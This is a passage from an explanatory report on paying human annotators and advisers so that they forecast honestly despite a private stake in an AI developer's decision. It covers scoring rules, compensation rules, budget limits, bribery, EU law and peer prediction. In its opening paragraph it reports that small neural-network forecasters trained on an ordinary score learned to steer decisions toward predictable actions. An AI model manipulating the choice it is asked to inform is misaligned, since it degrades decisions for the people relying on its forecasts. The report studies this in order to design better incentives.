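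The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, which is rarely true of people. Hudson intended the scheme mainly for AI forecasters and tested it on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate about all eight. Those trained on the ordinary score learned to steer the choice toward predictable actions, and the simulated decision maker's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level.

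### Selling the adviser shares

Another approach is to pay for good results. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single adviser a percentage of the profit and asking her which option to take. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a version in which the adviser also predicts the result of the option she recommends, and the developer always follows her recommendation. A decision scoring rule sets her pay from the prediction and the actual result. The rule is proper if she maximizes her expected pay by recommending the option she thinks best for the developer and predicting its result honestly. They proved that every proper rule amounts to giving her shares in the developer's result or selling them to her.

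For an option that either succeeds (O = 1) or fails (O = 0), a simple rule of this kind is

pay = b(2rO − r²)

where r is the chance of success that she reports. With b at $10, she receives 20r shares that each pay $1 if the option succeeds, and she pays 10r² dollars for them. Each share costs slightly more than the one before, and the last one costs r dollars. She should therefore keep buying until the price equals the chance of success she really believes in, and her purchase reveals that belief.

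If the true chance is q, her expected pay is b[q² − (r − q)²]. A misreport costs her as much as under the quadratic rule, but an honest adviser now earns more when the option is better. In the example, she expects $2.50 if she recommends model A and about 63 cents if she recommends B. (She can also lose up to $10 if the option fails, so the developer would have to add a fixed fee.)

The ordinary quadratic rule is this same formula plus a payment of b whenever the option fails. Because of that extra payment, an adviser who forecasts 25% earns $5 more if the model fails than if it succeeds, so she is betting against the developer she advises. Under a proper decision scoring rule, she can never own a negative number of shares.

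This restriction also applies to groups of advisers when any of them might have any piece of information. No adviser may profit from the project's failure, and the developer can't pay advisers according to how much they change its mind, the way a prediction market does. An adviser whose information turns out to be useless will still expect to earn something.

### Why other rewards for accuracy favor predictable options

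A developer might want to know more than the average result, such as how likely a disaster is or how widely the results could vary, and might offer a bonus for accurate answers. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no proper rule can strictly reward honesty about anything in the option's results except their expected value.

In their example, the best option has several equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to have a bad outcome. Suppose the developer pays by the quadratic score and the best option has four possible outcomes. An honest adviser then expects a score of 1/4 for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so she will recommend the bad one.

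Suppose a rule pays more for honest predictions about a steady option than about a risky one with the same average value. If the steady option became worse by a small enough amount, the adviser would still earn more by recommending it, even though the risky option would now be better. A proper rule must therefore pay the same amount, V, for honest predictions about any two options with the same average value.

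If X and Y are two such options, a third option, M, could become X or Y on the flip of a coin. M has the same average value as X and Y, so an honest prediction for M also earns V, averaged over the two outcomes of the flip. The prediction can't earn more than V in either case, or the adviser could earn more by lying. It therefore earns exactly V in both, so an adviser who describes X as if it were M loses nothing.

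The one exception is a developer that knows the options are far apart. Boeken and colleagues show that such a developer can add an accuracy bonus as long as it is too small to change the recommendation. If an adviser's shares are sure to be worth at least $50 more under the best option than under any other, the developer can safely offer up to $50 for an accurate forecast. But a developer that already knew this much might not need much advice.

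### Adding a stake

These schemes all assume that the adviser doesn't care which option the developer takes. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, notes that decision scoring rules don't screen for a private stake in the decision. A developer that knows the stake can subtract it from the adviser's pay, as Boutilier (2011) proposed in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, but suppose the developer hasn't done so.

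*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives a general condition under which advice stays honest. The pay an adviser loses by lying must exceed the most she can gain from the decision, plus an allowance for any influence she has over the evidence the developer uses to score her. The schemes above do badly by this standard because many of them work by making the adviser indifferent to the decision, so a very small stake can sway her.

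Suppose again that models A and B have chances of success of 50% and 25%, and that the deployment of B is worth $300 to an adviser. If the developer deploys the favorite 99% of the time and the other model 1% of the time, making B the favorite is worth $294 to her. The cheapest way for her to do this is to report both chances as about 37.5%, with B just ahead, which costs her about 31 cents when b is $10. To deter her, the developer would have to raise b to about $9,400. Because the developer divides scores by the probability of deployment, which can be as low as 1%, it might then owe her $940,000 for a single forecast.

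With one proxy for each model, each as noisy as those in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the same lie costs her about 3.5 cents. The developer would need to set b at $86,400, but it would never have to multiply the payment by 100.

Hudson's competition doesn't stop her either. She can report 51% for B and the true 50% for A. If her rival is honest, the developer deploys B, and she loses about 68 cents to the rival but gets a model she values at $300. The rival could prevent this by exaggerating A's chances, but would then give up the 68 cents.

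Collecting reports simultaneously helps more, because an annotator can't be sure that a lie will change the decision. If her report has a 1% chance of changing it, a $300 stake in the outcome adds only $3 to the expected value of lying. But that is still more than the ten cents, at most, that she loses by exaggerating one forecast by ten points.

Shares are the most promising of these schemes, because their value to the adviser grows with the importance of the decision. An adviser with a share s of the developer's result will recommend the better option if

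s × developer's gain ≥ her own loss

The gain is how much more the developer expects to make from the better option than the worse one. If the gain is $1 million and the forecaster would lose $300 if her favorite were rejected, a 0.03% share of the gain is enough to offset her loss.

Spreading the decision over many annotators doesn't reduce the share that each of them needs. An annotator with a thousandth of the influence has a thousandth as much effect on both the value of her share and her chance of getting the model she wants. If 1,000 annotators each have a stake of $300, each needs 0.03% of the $1 million gain, so the developer has to give away 30% of it, or $300,000. (Under the quadratic rule, spreading the influence does help, as in the averaging version of the running example.) The developer may have to pay even more, since a profit share is normally paid on a model's whole profit,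 not just on the difference between two models.

No share of the developer's gain is large enough when the options are nearly equal. A single adviser needs 30% of a $1,000 gain to offset her $300 loss, and if the gain is below $300, even all of it isn't enough. With one adviser this hardly matters, because the developer then loses less than $300 if she gets her way. Even an adviser with only a 10% share will never knowingly give advice that costs the developer more than $3,000. With 1,000 annotators the problem is serious, because the shares they need already add up to 100% when the gain is $300,000.

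### Which annotation tasks are like this?

Most annotation is not much like a decision market. An annotator who compares two answers can see both, and a golden question has a known answer whatever the developer deploys, so neither task leaves an untested option for her to lie about. Ordinary preference labels have no outcome to score, so none of the forecasting schemes applies to them directly.

The theory fits better when a developer asks a small group of people how candidate models would do after release, and then releases only one. For example, the developer might ask red-teamers to estimate the chance of serious misuse, or contractors to predict which version users will prefer. If the developer can get an answer before release, such as by having a panel rate the models, it should pay for predictions of that answer.

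Trying every option is also easier with software. A developer can serve each model to a small share of users and score both forecasts, whereas a company can't easily build a small fraction of a wind farm to test it. Small trials work well for questions such as which model users prefer, but they will probably miss rare disasters, and a developer shouldn't run one at all for a model that may be too dangerous to release.

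Shares work better for a senior adviser whose recommendation the developer usually follows than for a crowd of labelers. The developer also has to put a dollar value on the result, which Hudson considers difficult in general. Profit is easy to measure, but it may not be what the developer asked about. An annotator paid a share of subscription revenue to judge whether political answers are fair has a reason to approve the answers that sell subscriptions.

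## What payment cancels a stake the developer knows?

A developer that knows how much an annotator gains from a decision can subtract that amount from her pay. Craig Boutilier worked out the theory in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* and calls such payments compensation rules. Unlike shares in the developer's profit, they still work when the options are almost equally good for the developer. But the developer has to know the annotator's stake, and a small mistake about it can bring the whole problem back.

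### Subtracting the benefit

In Boutilier's example, a company's chief strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell well. The company will develop the product if the division head's forecast is above a cutoff. She gains influence if the company goes ahead but loses some if the product then fails, so her benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. Boutilier first assumes that the company knows her benefit in every case. He also assumes that it learns whatever outcome she forecast, regardless of its decision, just as the developer learns the panel's ruling. The company can therefore check her forecast even if it doesn't develop the product.

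Let r be her forecast, D(r) the decision the company takes because of it, and O the outcome. Boutilier proved that honesty is her best choice, whatever she believes, exactly when

pay = score(r, O) − benefit(D(r), O)

where the score is any proper scoring rule. If the score is strictly proper, honesty is her only best choice.

Her total gain is her pay plus her benefit from the decision. The benefit cancels the second term of the payment formula and leaves only the score, so she has the same incentives as a forecaster who wants only money. If a lie gets her a decision she prefers, her pay falls by exactly what she gains from the decision, plus any score she loses by lying.

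No other kind of payment works. If honesty maximizes the annotator's total gain whatever she believes, that total is by definition a proper score, and her pay must equal that score minus her benefit. A developer that pays an ordinary proper score and ignores the benefit will therefore get honest forecasts only if the score and the benefit add up to another proper score. They do if she always wants the same decision as the developer.

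### A $300 stake

In the threshold version of the running example, the cutoff is 0.5 and deployment is worth $300 to the annotator. Suppose her true belief q is below 0.5. The smallest lie that gets the model deployed is to report exactly 0.5, which costs her b(0.5 − q)² under the quadratic rule. She therefore lies whenever

b(0.5 − q)² < $300

If b is below $1,200, she lies however sure she is that the panel will call the answers unfair. Raising b narrows the range of beliefs at which she lies, but slowly. To make her honest unless her belief is within 0.05 of the cutoff, the developer has to set b at $300 / 0.05², or $120,000.

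Now suppose the developer subtracts $300 from her pay if it deploys the model. Reporting 0.5 still gets her a deployment worth $300, but the deduction cancels that gain, and she also loses b(0.5 − q)². Honest reporting is now her best choice at any b, including $10.

### Getting her to agree

If b is $10 and the developer deploys the model, the annotator earns at most $10 for her forecast, so after the deduction she owes at least $290. She isn't worse off overall, because she values the deployment at $300, but few contractors would pay $290 in cash for a result they liked.

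Boutilier gives two conditions for a payment that an adviser would accept. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q. Under the quadratic rule, G(q) = b[1 − q(1 − q)].

- Weak participation: G(q) is at least her expected benefit from the decision the developer takes. Her expected pay is then never negative.
- Strong participation: G(q) is at least her expected benefit from the decision she likes best. She then has no reason to refuse to forecast in the hope that the developer will choose her favorite without her.

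When b is $10, G(q) lies between $7.50 and $10, so the deduction alone violates both conditions. The developer can satisfy both by adding a fixed $300, which doesn't affect her choice of forecast. She then earns her quadratic score if the developer deploys the model, and if it doesn't, she earns her score plus $300, which in effect pays her for the deployment she gave up.

Strong participation can require compensation as large as the biggest difference any two decisions could make to her given the same outcome, which is $300 here. The developer owes the full amount only when it makes the decision she likes least, and it owes nothing to an adviser who always prefers the same decision it does. Boutilier concludes that experts with a stake are worth consulting if their interests roughly match the decision maker's, if their stake is small compared with the decision's value to the decision maker,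 or if the decision maker can make them forecast anyway. A manager can sometimes require a forecast from an employee who expects to lose by giving it, but a freelance annotator can decline the task.

Settling for weak participation would save the developer little money when the annotator's belief is near the cutoff. If the belief is 0.5, the developer deploys the model, and the annotator's total gain must be at least $300 or her expected pay would be negative. An annotator who believes 0.49 could get almost the same total by reporting 0.5, so the developer has to pay her nearly $300 for an honest forecast that blocks the model.

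### Getting the stake slightly wrong

Suppose the developer thinks the stake is $280 and deducts that. The annotator still gains $20 from deployment, so she lies whenever b(0.5 − q)² is less than $20. With b at $10, even the largest lie she could need costs her only $2.50, so she behaves exactly as if the developer had deducted nothing. The developer would have to set b at $8,000 to confine her lies to beliefs within 0.05 of the cutoff. If the developer instead deducts too much, say $320, the annotator gains $20 if the model isn't deployed, and she may report just under 0.5 when she believes slightly more.

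Boutilier derived general limits on the damage. Suppose the developer knows each of the adviser's benefits only to within a range of width δ, and deducts some amount from inside the range. It might underestimate her benefit from one decision by δ and overestimate her benefit from another by δ, so she can gain at most 2δ by lying. If the developer always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ. She never tells a lie that costs more than she can gain, so under the quadratic rule

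size of her misreport ≤ √(δ / b)

With δ at $20 and b at $8,000, this gives the example's 0.05. (Without the same-point policy, δ becomes 2δ.) Because of the square root, halving the largest lie requires quadrupling the payment or cutting the uncertainty to a quarter.

The developer's loss has a limit too. Let L be how much the advantage of deploying over not deploying changes as the probability of a fair ruling goes from 0 to 1. Boutilier's limit for a choice like this one then works out to

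developer's loss ≤ L × √(δ / b)

Suppose deploying gains the developer $500,000 if the panel rules the answers fair and loses it $500,000 otherwise, so L is $1 million. If the annotator lies only when her belief is within 0.05 of the cutoff, a lie costs the developer at most $50,000 in expectation. Most lies cost less, because the developer is nearly indifferent when the true probability is close to the cutoff. If her belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected loss averaged over all her possible beliefs is $1,250.

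A lie that doesn't change the decision doesn't harm the developer, so the score only has to penalize lies that cross the cutoff. Boutilier therefore suggests concentrating the penalty near cutoffs and making it largest where a wrong decision would do the most harm. A simple formula of this kind pays b if the forecast and the ruling fall on the same side of 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An annotator who believes 45% expects 0.55b if she is honest and 0.45b if she reports 0.5. The lie lowers her expected pay by b/10, compared with b/400 under the quadratic rule.

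| Deducted on deployment | What she still gains from deployment | b needed, quadratic rule | b needed, same-side bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | $120,000 | $3,000 |
| $280 | $20 | $8,000 | $200 |
| $300 | Nothing | Any | Any |

The last two columns give the top payment that keeps the annotator honest when her belief is more than 0.05 from the cutoff. With the same-side bonus, the developer learns only whether to deploy, since forecasts of 0.1 and 0.4 earn the same. Adding a small quadratic payment would give her a reason to be exact. For a single decision with a known cutoff, a rough estimate of the stake and a bonus of a few hundred dollars may be enough.

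The developer could also keep its cutoff secret. An annotator who doesn't know the cutoff can't tell which lies would change the decision, so she has less to gain from lying, but Boutilier notes that she will still lie if she thinks she has a good enough idea of the cutoff. A compensation rule works whether or not she knows it. The developer can promise to deduct from her pay whatever benefit she gets from its decision, and she doesn't need to know what it would have decided if she had given a different forecast.

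Boutilier also suggests that a developer who does not know the exact stake could make honesty optimal by deciding partly at random whether to deploy, so that a slightly higher forecast makes deployment only slightly more likely. However, forecasters would still gain from very small lies under a smooth score, and Wüthrich and colleagues later proved that when stakes are private, no finite budget can rule out manipulation of a decision that depends on the forecasts in any way.

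### Many annotators

Deductions can be smaller when each annotator has little influence. In the averaging version of the running example, 1,000 annotators each have a stake of $1,000 in how often the model gives the answer. Most of an annotator's benefit comes from other people's forecasts, which she can't change, so the developer only has to deduct the part that comes from her own forecast r, which is r × $1. Honest annotators expect at least $7.50 before the deduction when b is $10, so they would still accept the work.

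Mistakes about the stake also matter less here. With no deduction, each annotator does best by exaggerating her forecast by five percentage points. With a deduction based on a stake misjudged by 20%, she does best by misreporting by one point. In the threshold version with b at $10, the same mistake leaves $60 at stake, which is more than enough to make her lie whatever she believes.

Collecting forecasts through a market is more expensive. In an ordinary market, the organizer ends up paying only for the final forecast. Boutilier found that this saving disappears when traders care about the decision. A trader who likes the decision the current forecast would produce may prefer not to trade, so the organizer has to compensate her for giving up that decision. The total subsidy grows in proportion to the number of traders, even if they all want the same thing.

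### Answers that nobody can check

Compensation rules start from a score, and computing a score requires an outcome. A developer that asks for preferences has no outcome to score against, but it can still deduct an annotator's benefit from her pay. Every answer then gives her the same total, so she has no positive reason to be honest.

*Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) studies a case closer to preference labels. An adviser knows the best value of some setting, between 0 and 1, but wants it set higher by a known amount c. The decision maker can never check her reports. It can commit to a payment for each report but not to a decision, and it can't charge her. In the main example, each side loses the square of the distance between the chosen value and its own ideal.

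If the decision maker believes her, raising her report a little above the truth is worth 2c to her per unit. Her pay must therefore fall by 2c per unit as her report rises, and the cheapest such payment is

pay = 2c(1 − r)

The decision maker can always buy complete honesty by paying her most for the reports she least wants to give. Krishna and Morgan proved that it should never do so. To get honest reports near the top of the range, it has to raise the payment for every lower report too, and the extra precision isn't worth the expense. If all values are equally likely, the best contract pays for exact reports over at most the lowest quarter of the range. Above that, it pays nothing and the decision maker accepts vague reports.

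Suppose the setting is how often a chatbot should decline to take sides, the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher than the best value, and missing by the whole range would cost either side $1,000. Complete honesty then costs the decision maker $100 on average, while ignoring the adviser and choosing 0.5 would cost only about $83. But if the adviser cared a hundredth as much as the decision maker, honesty would cost $1 on average, which is nearly always worth paying.

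### Finding out what the stake is

In the 2012 version of his paper, Boutilier defends the assumption that a decision maker knows roughly what an adviser wants. He thinks it would be unheard of for a chief strategy officer to have no idea what a division head would gain from a new product. He adds that employees usually want much the same things as their company, and that outside consultants usually have little stake in any one decision.

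A developer can plausibly know an annotator's stake when it is financial. For example, a red-teamer may get a follow-up contract only if the developer releases the model, and the developer knows what that contract is worth. But a developer can't look up what a political result is worth to a particular person. An annotator might also have a different stake in each of several hundred items, such as a large one in a question on abortion and none in a question on cooking.

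When payments are small, the developer must estimate the stake very accurately. With the quadratic rule and b at $10, the developer must know the stake to within 2.5 cents to keep lies within 0.05 of the cutoff. With the same-side bonus, it must know the stake to within a dollar.

Boutilier says that deducting an average stake may work reasonably well in practice, depending on how stakes vary, but won't ensure honesty in general. Suppose half of the possible annotators value deployment at $600 and the other half don't care. Deducting $300 from whichever one the developer hires leaves the enthusiasts with a $300 reason to get the model deployed and gives the others a $300 reason to block it.

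The developer could ask annotators what their stakes are, but they would have reason to lie about those too. If it pays them their stated stake when it doesn't deploy the model, an annotator with a $300 stake in deployment could claim $1,000. She would then gain $700 if the model were blocked, so she would want to slant her forecast against deployment instead of towards it. If the developer instead deducts the stated stake when it deploys the model, she would do best to claim she has none, which would leave her original motive unchanged.

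Boutilier reports preliminary results with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a developer that always takes the best option can't in general get honest reports of both the stake and the forecast. Wüthrich and colleagues add the practical obstacle that a questionnaire covering everything relevant to an expert's choice would have to include her private data, how she thinks it bears on the outcome, and what she believes other experts know.

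The developer might learn more by watching what annotators do. It could check whether their past labels lean one way on contested questions, or offer them real choices between money and influence over a model. But past labels show the direction of a stake better than its size, and an annotator who knows that her choices will set her future pay still has the same reasons to misrepresent her stake.

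### Pay that depends on politics

Estimating stakes from past labels may also be illegal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) forbids digital labor platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs from personal data. It covers online work and self-employed people, and applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. A labeling platform that estimated its annotators' politics from their answers and adjusted their bonuses accordingly would appear to violate the directive.

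The directive also requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use in decisions about pay and how much each one counts, so a platform could not hide a deduction of this kind. It is less clear whether the clause on inferring opinions covers a person who openly asks annotators what a decision is worth to them and sets their pay by hand, though other laws on data protection or discrimination may apply.

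Most EU countries have yet to put these rules into national law. All but four missed the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't even published a draft.

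Even where the law allows it, annotators may find such a scheme unfair. Suppose three annotators make the same forecast with equal care. One wants the model deployed, one opposes deployment, and one is indifferent. If the developer doesn't deploy the model, the first gets $300 extra and the other two get nothing extra. If the developer does deploy it, the opponent gets the extra money. The indifferent annotator gets nothing extra either way, although her forecasts were the easiest to trust from the start. Paying everybody the same $300 when the model isn't deployed would look fairer, but it would cancel the stake only of those who value deployment at $300.

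Financial stakes raise fewer of these problems. Suppose a red-teamer will lose a follow-up contract worth $300 to her if the developer doesn't release the model. The developer can cancel that stake by promising to pay her $300 in that case. The amount is in the contract, so she can't exaggerate it, and the developer doesn't have to ask about her politics.

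## What can a limited budget do about stakes the developer does not know?

A developer can cancel a stake whose size it knows, such as a $300 contract. If it doesn't know what a decision is worth to an annotator, it can still raise the reward for accuracy until she loses more from a large lie than she gains. But no reward can do this for every small lie.

### The best lie in the averaging version

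Under the quadratic rule, halving a lie halves what an annotator gains from it but quarters what it costs her, so a small enough lie always leaves her better off.

In the averaging version of the running example, let n be the number of annotators and c the stake of each one. If an annotator exaggerates by d, her net gain is

c × d / n − b × d²

This is largest when the extra gain from a slightly bigger lie, c/n, equals the extra cost, 2bd. Her best exaggeration is therefore

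d = c / (2bn)

With 1,000 annotators who each have a stake of $1,000, the numbers are:

| Top payment to each | Top payment to all | Best exaggeration | Her net gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000 | 0.50 | 25 cents |
| $10 | $10,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 cents |
| $50 | $50,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 cents |

An annotator who thinks the panel has a 30% chance of calling the answer fair reports 80% when the top payment is $1 and 31% when it is $50.

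Hiring more annotators doesn't reduce the cost of limiting exaggeration. To hold it at 0.01 on a single question, the developer could offer 100 people up to $500 each or 10,000 people up to $5 each, and either way the total could reach $50,000. Honest annotators earn at least three-quarters of the top payment on average, so the developer would pay at least about $37,500. An annotator's best exaggeration is her stake divided by twice the total budget, n × b. If her stake is only $10, a budget of $500 holds the exaggeration at 0.01, and $50 holds it at 0.1.

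The last row of the table assumes that people will lie for half a cent. Many wouldn't bother, and anyone who would give up a penny to avoid lying would be honest. But the formula also assumes that annotators know how little influence they have, and an annotator who overestimates her influence will exaggerate more than the formula predicts.

### Could a cleverer payment formula stop small lies?

A payment formula would penalize small lies more heavily if its expected payment had a sharp corner at the truth instead of flattening out there. The same-side bonus has such a corner at 0.5. But because the developer doesn't know the annotator's belief, the formula would need a corner at every possible belief, and no finite budget can pay for that.

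To see why, let W(r) be the amount that an annotator who reports r has riding on the outcome, meaning her pay if the event happens minus her pay if it doesn't. If every payment lies between 0 and b, W lies between −b and b. Now take two beliefs, x and a higher one, y. Someone who believes x could report y, and someone who believes y could report x. Under any proper rule, the costs of these two lies add up to

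(y − x) × [W(y) − W(x)]

The scale from 0 to 1 can be divided into K equal steps of length 1/K. The increases in W add up to at most 2b, so the total of this cost over all the steps is at most 2b/K. The total gain is the value of raising a report from 0 to 1, which doesn't depend on K and is $1 in the averaging version. If b is $10 and K is 25, the costs add up to at most 80 cents, which is less than the $1 gain. At least one step must then gain an annotator more than it costs her, so for some belief she profits from a lie of 0.04. Raising b only means the developer has to look at smaller steps to find a profitable lie.

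### A limit for every mechanism

Wüthrich and colleagues extended this argument to many annotators and to any method of turning their reports into a decision. The developer has a fixed budget for all payments together and may use any strictly proper payment rules, including ones that depend on other people's reports. It also has a target, which is the decision it would take if it knew everyone's true beliefs. They proved that unless the target ignores those beliefs entirely, the actual decision will miss it in some cases. For small stakes, the miss in the worst case is at least

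(1/16) × (total stake / budget) × sensitivity

apart from a correction that shrinks with the square of the total stake. The total stake is the sum of everyone's stakes, whichever direction they point in.

If the target jumps at some point, a larger budget doesn't shrink this limit. In the threshold version, the probability of deployment should jump from 0 to 1 when the forecast reaches 0.5. For some beliefs, the actual probability will be off by at least a sixteenth, however small the stake.

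The theorem also covers developers who try to correct for lies. Suppose a developer pays half of its 1,000 annotators on a $10 scale and the other half on a $20 scale. If the annotators expect the developer to use the plain average, the first half exaggerates by 0.05 and the second by 0.025. The developer could subtract the difference, 0.025, from the second group's average to recover the truth. But once annotators learn of the correction, those in the first group understate by 0.1, because a higher report from them now lowers the result. Those in the second group now have more influence, so they exaggerate by 0.1. The corrected result ends up 0.3 too high, which is much worse than the plain average.

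### What sensitivity measures

Sensitivity describes how sharply the decision responds to changes in the reports. For the formal definition, choose k annotators, a starting report for everyone, and a change of at most s for each of the k. They make their changes one at a time, in random order. Add up how much the decision moves at each change, ignoring direction, and let M(k, s) be the largest average total that any such choice can produce. Then

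sensitivity = the largest value of M(k, s)² / [s × k × log(3k)]

over every possible k and s.

The random order matters because a developer might try to spend its whole budget on whichever annotator has the most influence at the moment. When the order is random, the payments available to the annotators as they take their turns add up, on average, to at most the budget times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. The formula contains a logarithm because this sum grows about as fast as the logarithm of k.

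For a plain average of n reports, one change of size s moves the decision by s/n, so M(k, s) is k × s/n. The formula is largest when all n annotators move across the whole scale, which makes the sensitivity 1/[n × log(3n)]. With 1,000 annotators, it is about 0.000125.

If the decision responds twice as steeply to the average report, sensitivity quadruples, because annotators tell lies twice as large and each lie has twice the effect. A developer can therefore cut the distortion to a quarter by letting the model's behavior range only from 25% to 75% as the average report goes from 0 to 1, but this also halves the response to honest reports.

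### Paying most where the decision is steepest

Boutilier had suggested concentrating penalties near cutoffs. Wüthrich and colleagues turned a similar idea into a payment formula, the adaptive-payment mechanism, for decisions that have no jumps. It spreads half of the incentive evenly over the scale and distributes the other half according to how steeply the decision responds. With one annotator, the expected cost of moving her report slightly further from the truth is

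(budget / 6) × (1 + steepness) × distance from the truth

per unit, where steepness is the slope of the decision at that report divided by its average slope.

Suppose the probability of deployment rises evenly from 0 to 1 as an annotator's forecast goes from 49% to 51%, so the slope there is 50 times the average. Her stake is a thousandth of the budget, and her true belief is 49%. Under the quadratic rule, she reports 51% and the model is certain to be deployed. Under the adaptive formula, she exaggerates by about 0.6 percentage points, which raises the probability of deployment to 29%.

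Wüthrich and colleagues proved that this mechanism misses the target by at most six times the ratio of total stake to budget, multiplied by a second measure of sensitivity. For a plain average of n reports, the second measure is 1/n. For decisions that change in a straight line between a minimum and a maximum, the two measures differ by at most a constant and a logarithm. Therefore, no other mechanism can do much better as stakes, budgets and crowds grow.

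The constants are large, however. In the averaging version with b at $10, the total stake is $1 million and the budget is $10,000, a ratio of 100. The upper limit on the miss is 6 × 100/1,000, or 0.6. The lower limit, including the correction for large stakes, is about 0.00006. The actual exaggeration under the quadratic rule is 0.05, which is half of 100/1,000. The two limits are so far apart partly because the proof of the lower limit gives the whole stake to one annotator, who cannot move an average of 1,000 reports by more than 0.001.

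The adaptive formula itself does worse than the quadratic rule here. The decision is equally steep everywhere, so the formula has no steeper region in which to concentrate the money, and it penalizes lies only a sixth as much as a quadratic rule with the same budget. Under the formula, annotators would exaggerate by 0.3. Unless the developer rescales the payments, the formula beats the quadratic rule only where the decision is more than 11 times as steep as its average.

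The theorems are useful mainly for showing what a developer can change. It can raise the budget, make the decision respond less sharply to annotations, or add annotators. Wüthrich and colleagues find the last option especially attractive because it doesn't require a larger budget, but it works only if the total stake stays the same. Hiring more indifferent people dilutes the exaggeration of a single annotator with a $1,000 stake. But if every new annotator also has a $1,000 stake in the same direction, the total stake grows in proportion to the number of annotators, and the average stays just as wrong.

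### Bribery and conviction

By contrast, Wüthrich and colleagues showed that a large enough budget can remove manipulation completely when an outsider bribes annotators who don't care about the decision themselves.

In the flood-barrier example, the city will spend between $30 million and $130 million, depending on the average forecast of 20 experts. A construction company earns a 5% profit on whatever the city spends, so it offers the experts a share of the spending. The city has budgeted $5 million to pay the experts under the adaptive mechanism.

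Suppose the bribes add up to a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. The upper limit on manipulation implies that the experts' lies raise spending by at most $600,000, which earns the company at most $30,000. But the company has to pay the bribes on every dollar the city spends, including what it would have spent anyway. The city always spends at least $30 million, so the bribes cost at least $30,000. A bribe ten times as large would have at most ten times the effect and cost at least ten times as much, so the company can't profit from a bribe of any size.

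A sincere believer doesn't face this problem because nobody has to pay her to care about the decision. A small lie benefits her a little by influencing the decision and reduces her pay by almost nothing, whereas a company has to pay for even the smallest lie.

Adding experts also works better against a briber than against a crowd of believers, because the company's profit doesn't grow when the city consults more people, while the believers' total stake does. In the example, the sufficient budget against a briber is $100 million divided by the number of experts, or $5 million for 20 experts and $1 million for 100.

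This protection depends on how the briber pays. A company that rewarded the experts only for spending above the $30 million minimum wouldn't be paying for what the city would spend anyway. If the honest forecasts called for spending close to the minimum, a small enough bribe would be profitable again. The theorem also requires that the decision never fall to zero. It can fall to zero in the averaging version, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a large enough budget exists. A developer could make the theorem apply by having the model give the answer at least some of the time, whatever the annotators report.

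### Loans in Uganda

Wüthrich and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether the mechanism could be worth its cost. They based it on a lending study in four Ugandan villages, where 79 farmers each borrowed about $80 after other villagers reported how likely each farmer was to repay. The villagers gave 340 reports, and 85% of the farmers repaid in full.

The simulated lender earns 20% interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole loan otherwise. It bases the size of each loan on the average report and always lends at least a minimum amount. The briber, who might be a friend of the borrower, gains 10% of the loan.

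A lender who gave everyone the maximum loan would earn 2% on average. After paying 500 people to report on each borrower, the simulated lender earned 3.75% of the maximum loan, or 5% of the money it lent if it aimed for the best return per dollar. With 1,000 people, these figures rose to 4% and 5.7%. With ten people and the same lending rule, the lender earned about 1.9%, slightly less than the 2% from lending to everyone, but a rule that responded less sharply to the reports earned more than 2%.

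The simulation sets the budget high enough for the theorem to guarantee honesty and then assumes that every report is truthful, so it doesn't test whether people would be honest. The lending study itself didn't use the adaptive formula. By the theorem, less than a dollar would be enough to price out the briber on an $80 loan with 500 people reporting. That is under a fifth of a cent each, too little to make anyone think hard about a neighbor's finances. The researchers acknowledge this conflict between wanting a large crowd and paying each member enough to care.

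### When no outcome will ever settle the question

Preference labels have no outcome to score against, so the developer has to fall back on peer prediction. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, allow for outside stakes in such a scheme by requiring honesty to pay better than lying by a chosen margin. That margin should be at least as large as anything an annotator could gain elsewhere from the lie, so the developer needs only an upper limit on the gain, not its exact size or direction.

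In their example, Alice hires a plumber who has an 80% chance of being good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%. A website then asks her whether she was satisfied and pays her only if her answer matches another customer's. It pays $1.54 if both say they were satisfied and $2.62 if both say they weren't. If Alice was satisfied, she thinks there is an 87% chance that the other customer was too, so she expects $1.34 for telling the truth and 34 cents for lying. If she wasn't satisfied, she expects $1.60 for telling the truth and 60 cents for lying. In both cases she expects to earn a dollar more by being honest, and the website pays about $1.41 per report on average.

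Alice has only two possible answers, so she can't tell a tiny lie, and a finite payment can make honesty her best choice despite a stake. One label out of 1,000 would be worth $1 to an annotator with a $1,000 stake. If annotators' labels were as informative about one another as these customers' reports, about $1,400 would keep all 1,000 labels honest. But the customers' experiences are only good or bad, while annotators comparing two chatbot answers range from certain to almost undecided. Someone who is almost undecided expects nearly the same pay for either label, so a small stake is enough to determine which one she reports.

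The calculation also assumes that everyone else is honest. If all customers say they were satisfied whatever happened, each earns $1.54, more than honest customers earn on average. Customers who want the plumber to get good ratings then gain from both the payment and the ratings. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises the reward for this agreement in the same proportion. Jurca and Faltings show that every scheme of this kind that compares an answer with just one other has this weakness.

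Their remedy is to compare each answer with at least three others and pay nothing when everybody agrees. With four customers, if exactly two of the other three reports match a customer's own, the formula pays about $6.30 for a positive report and about $12.40 for a negative one. Anyone who disagrees with an otherwise unanimous group gets a tiny bonus. If people want only money, honesty is then the only stable pattern in which everyone follows the same simple strategy.

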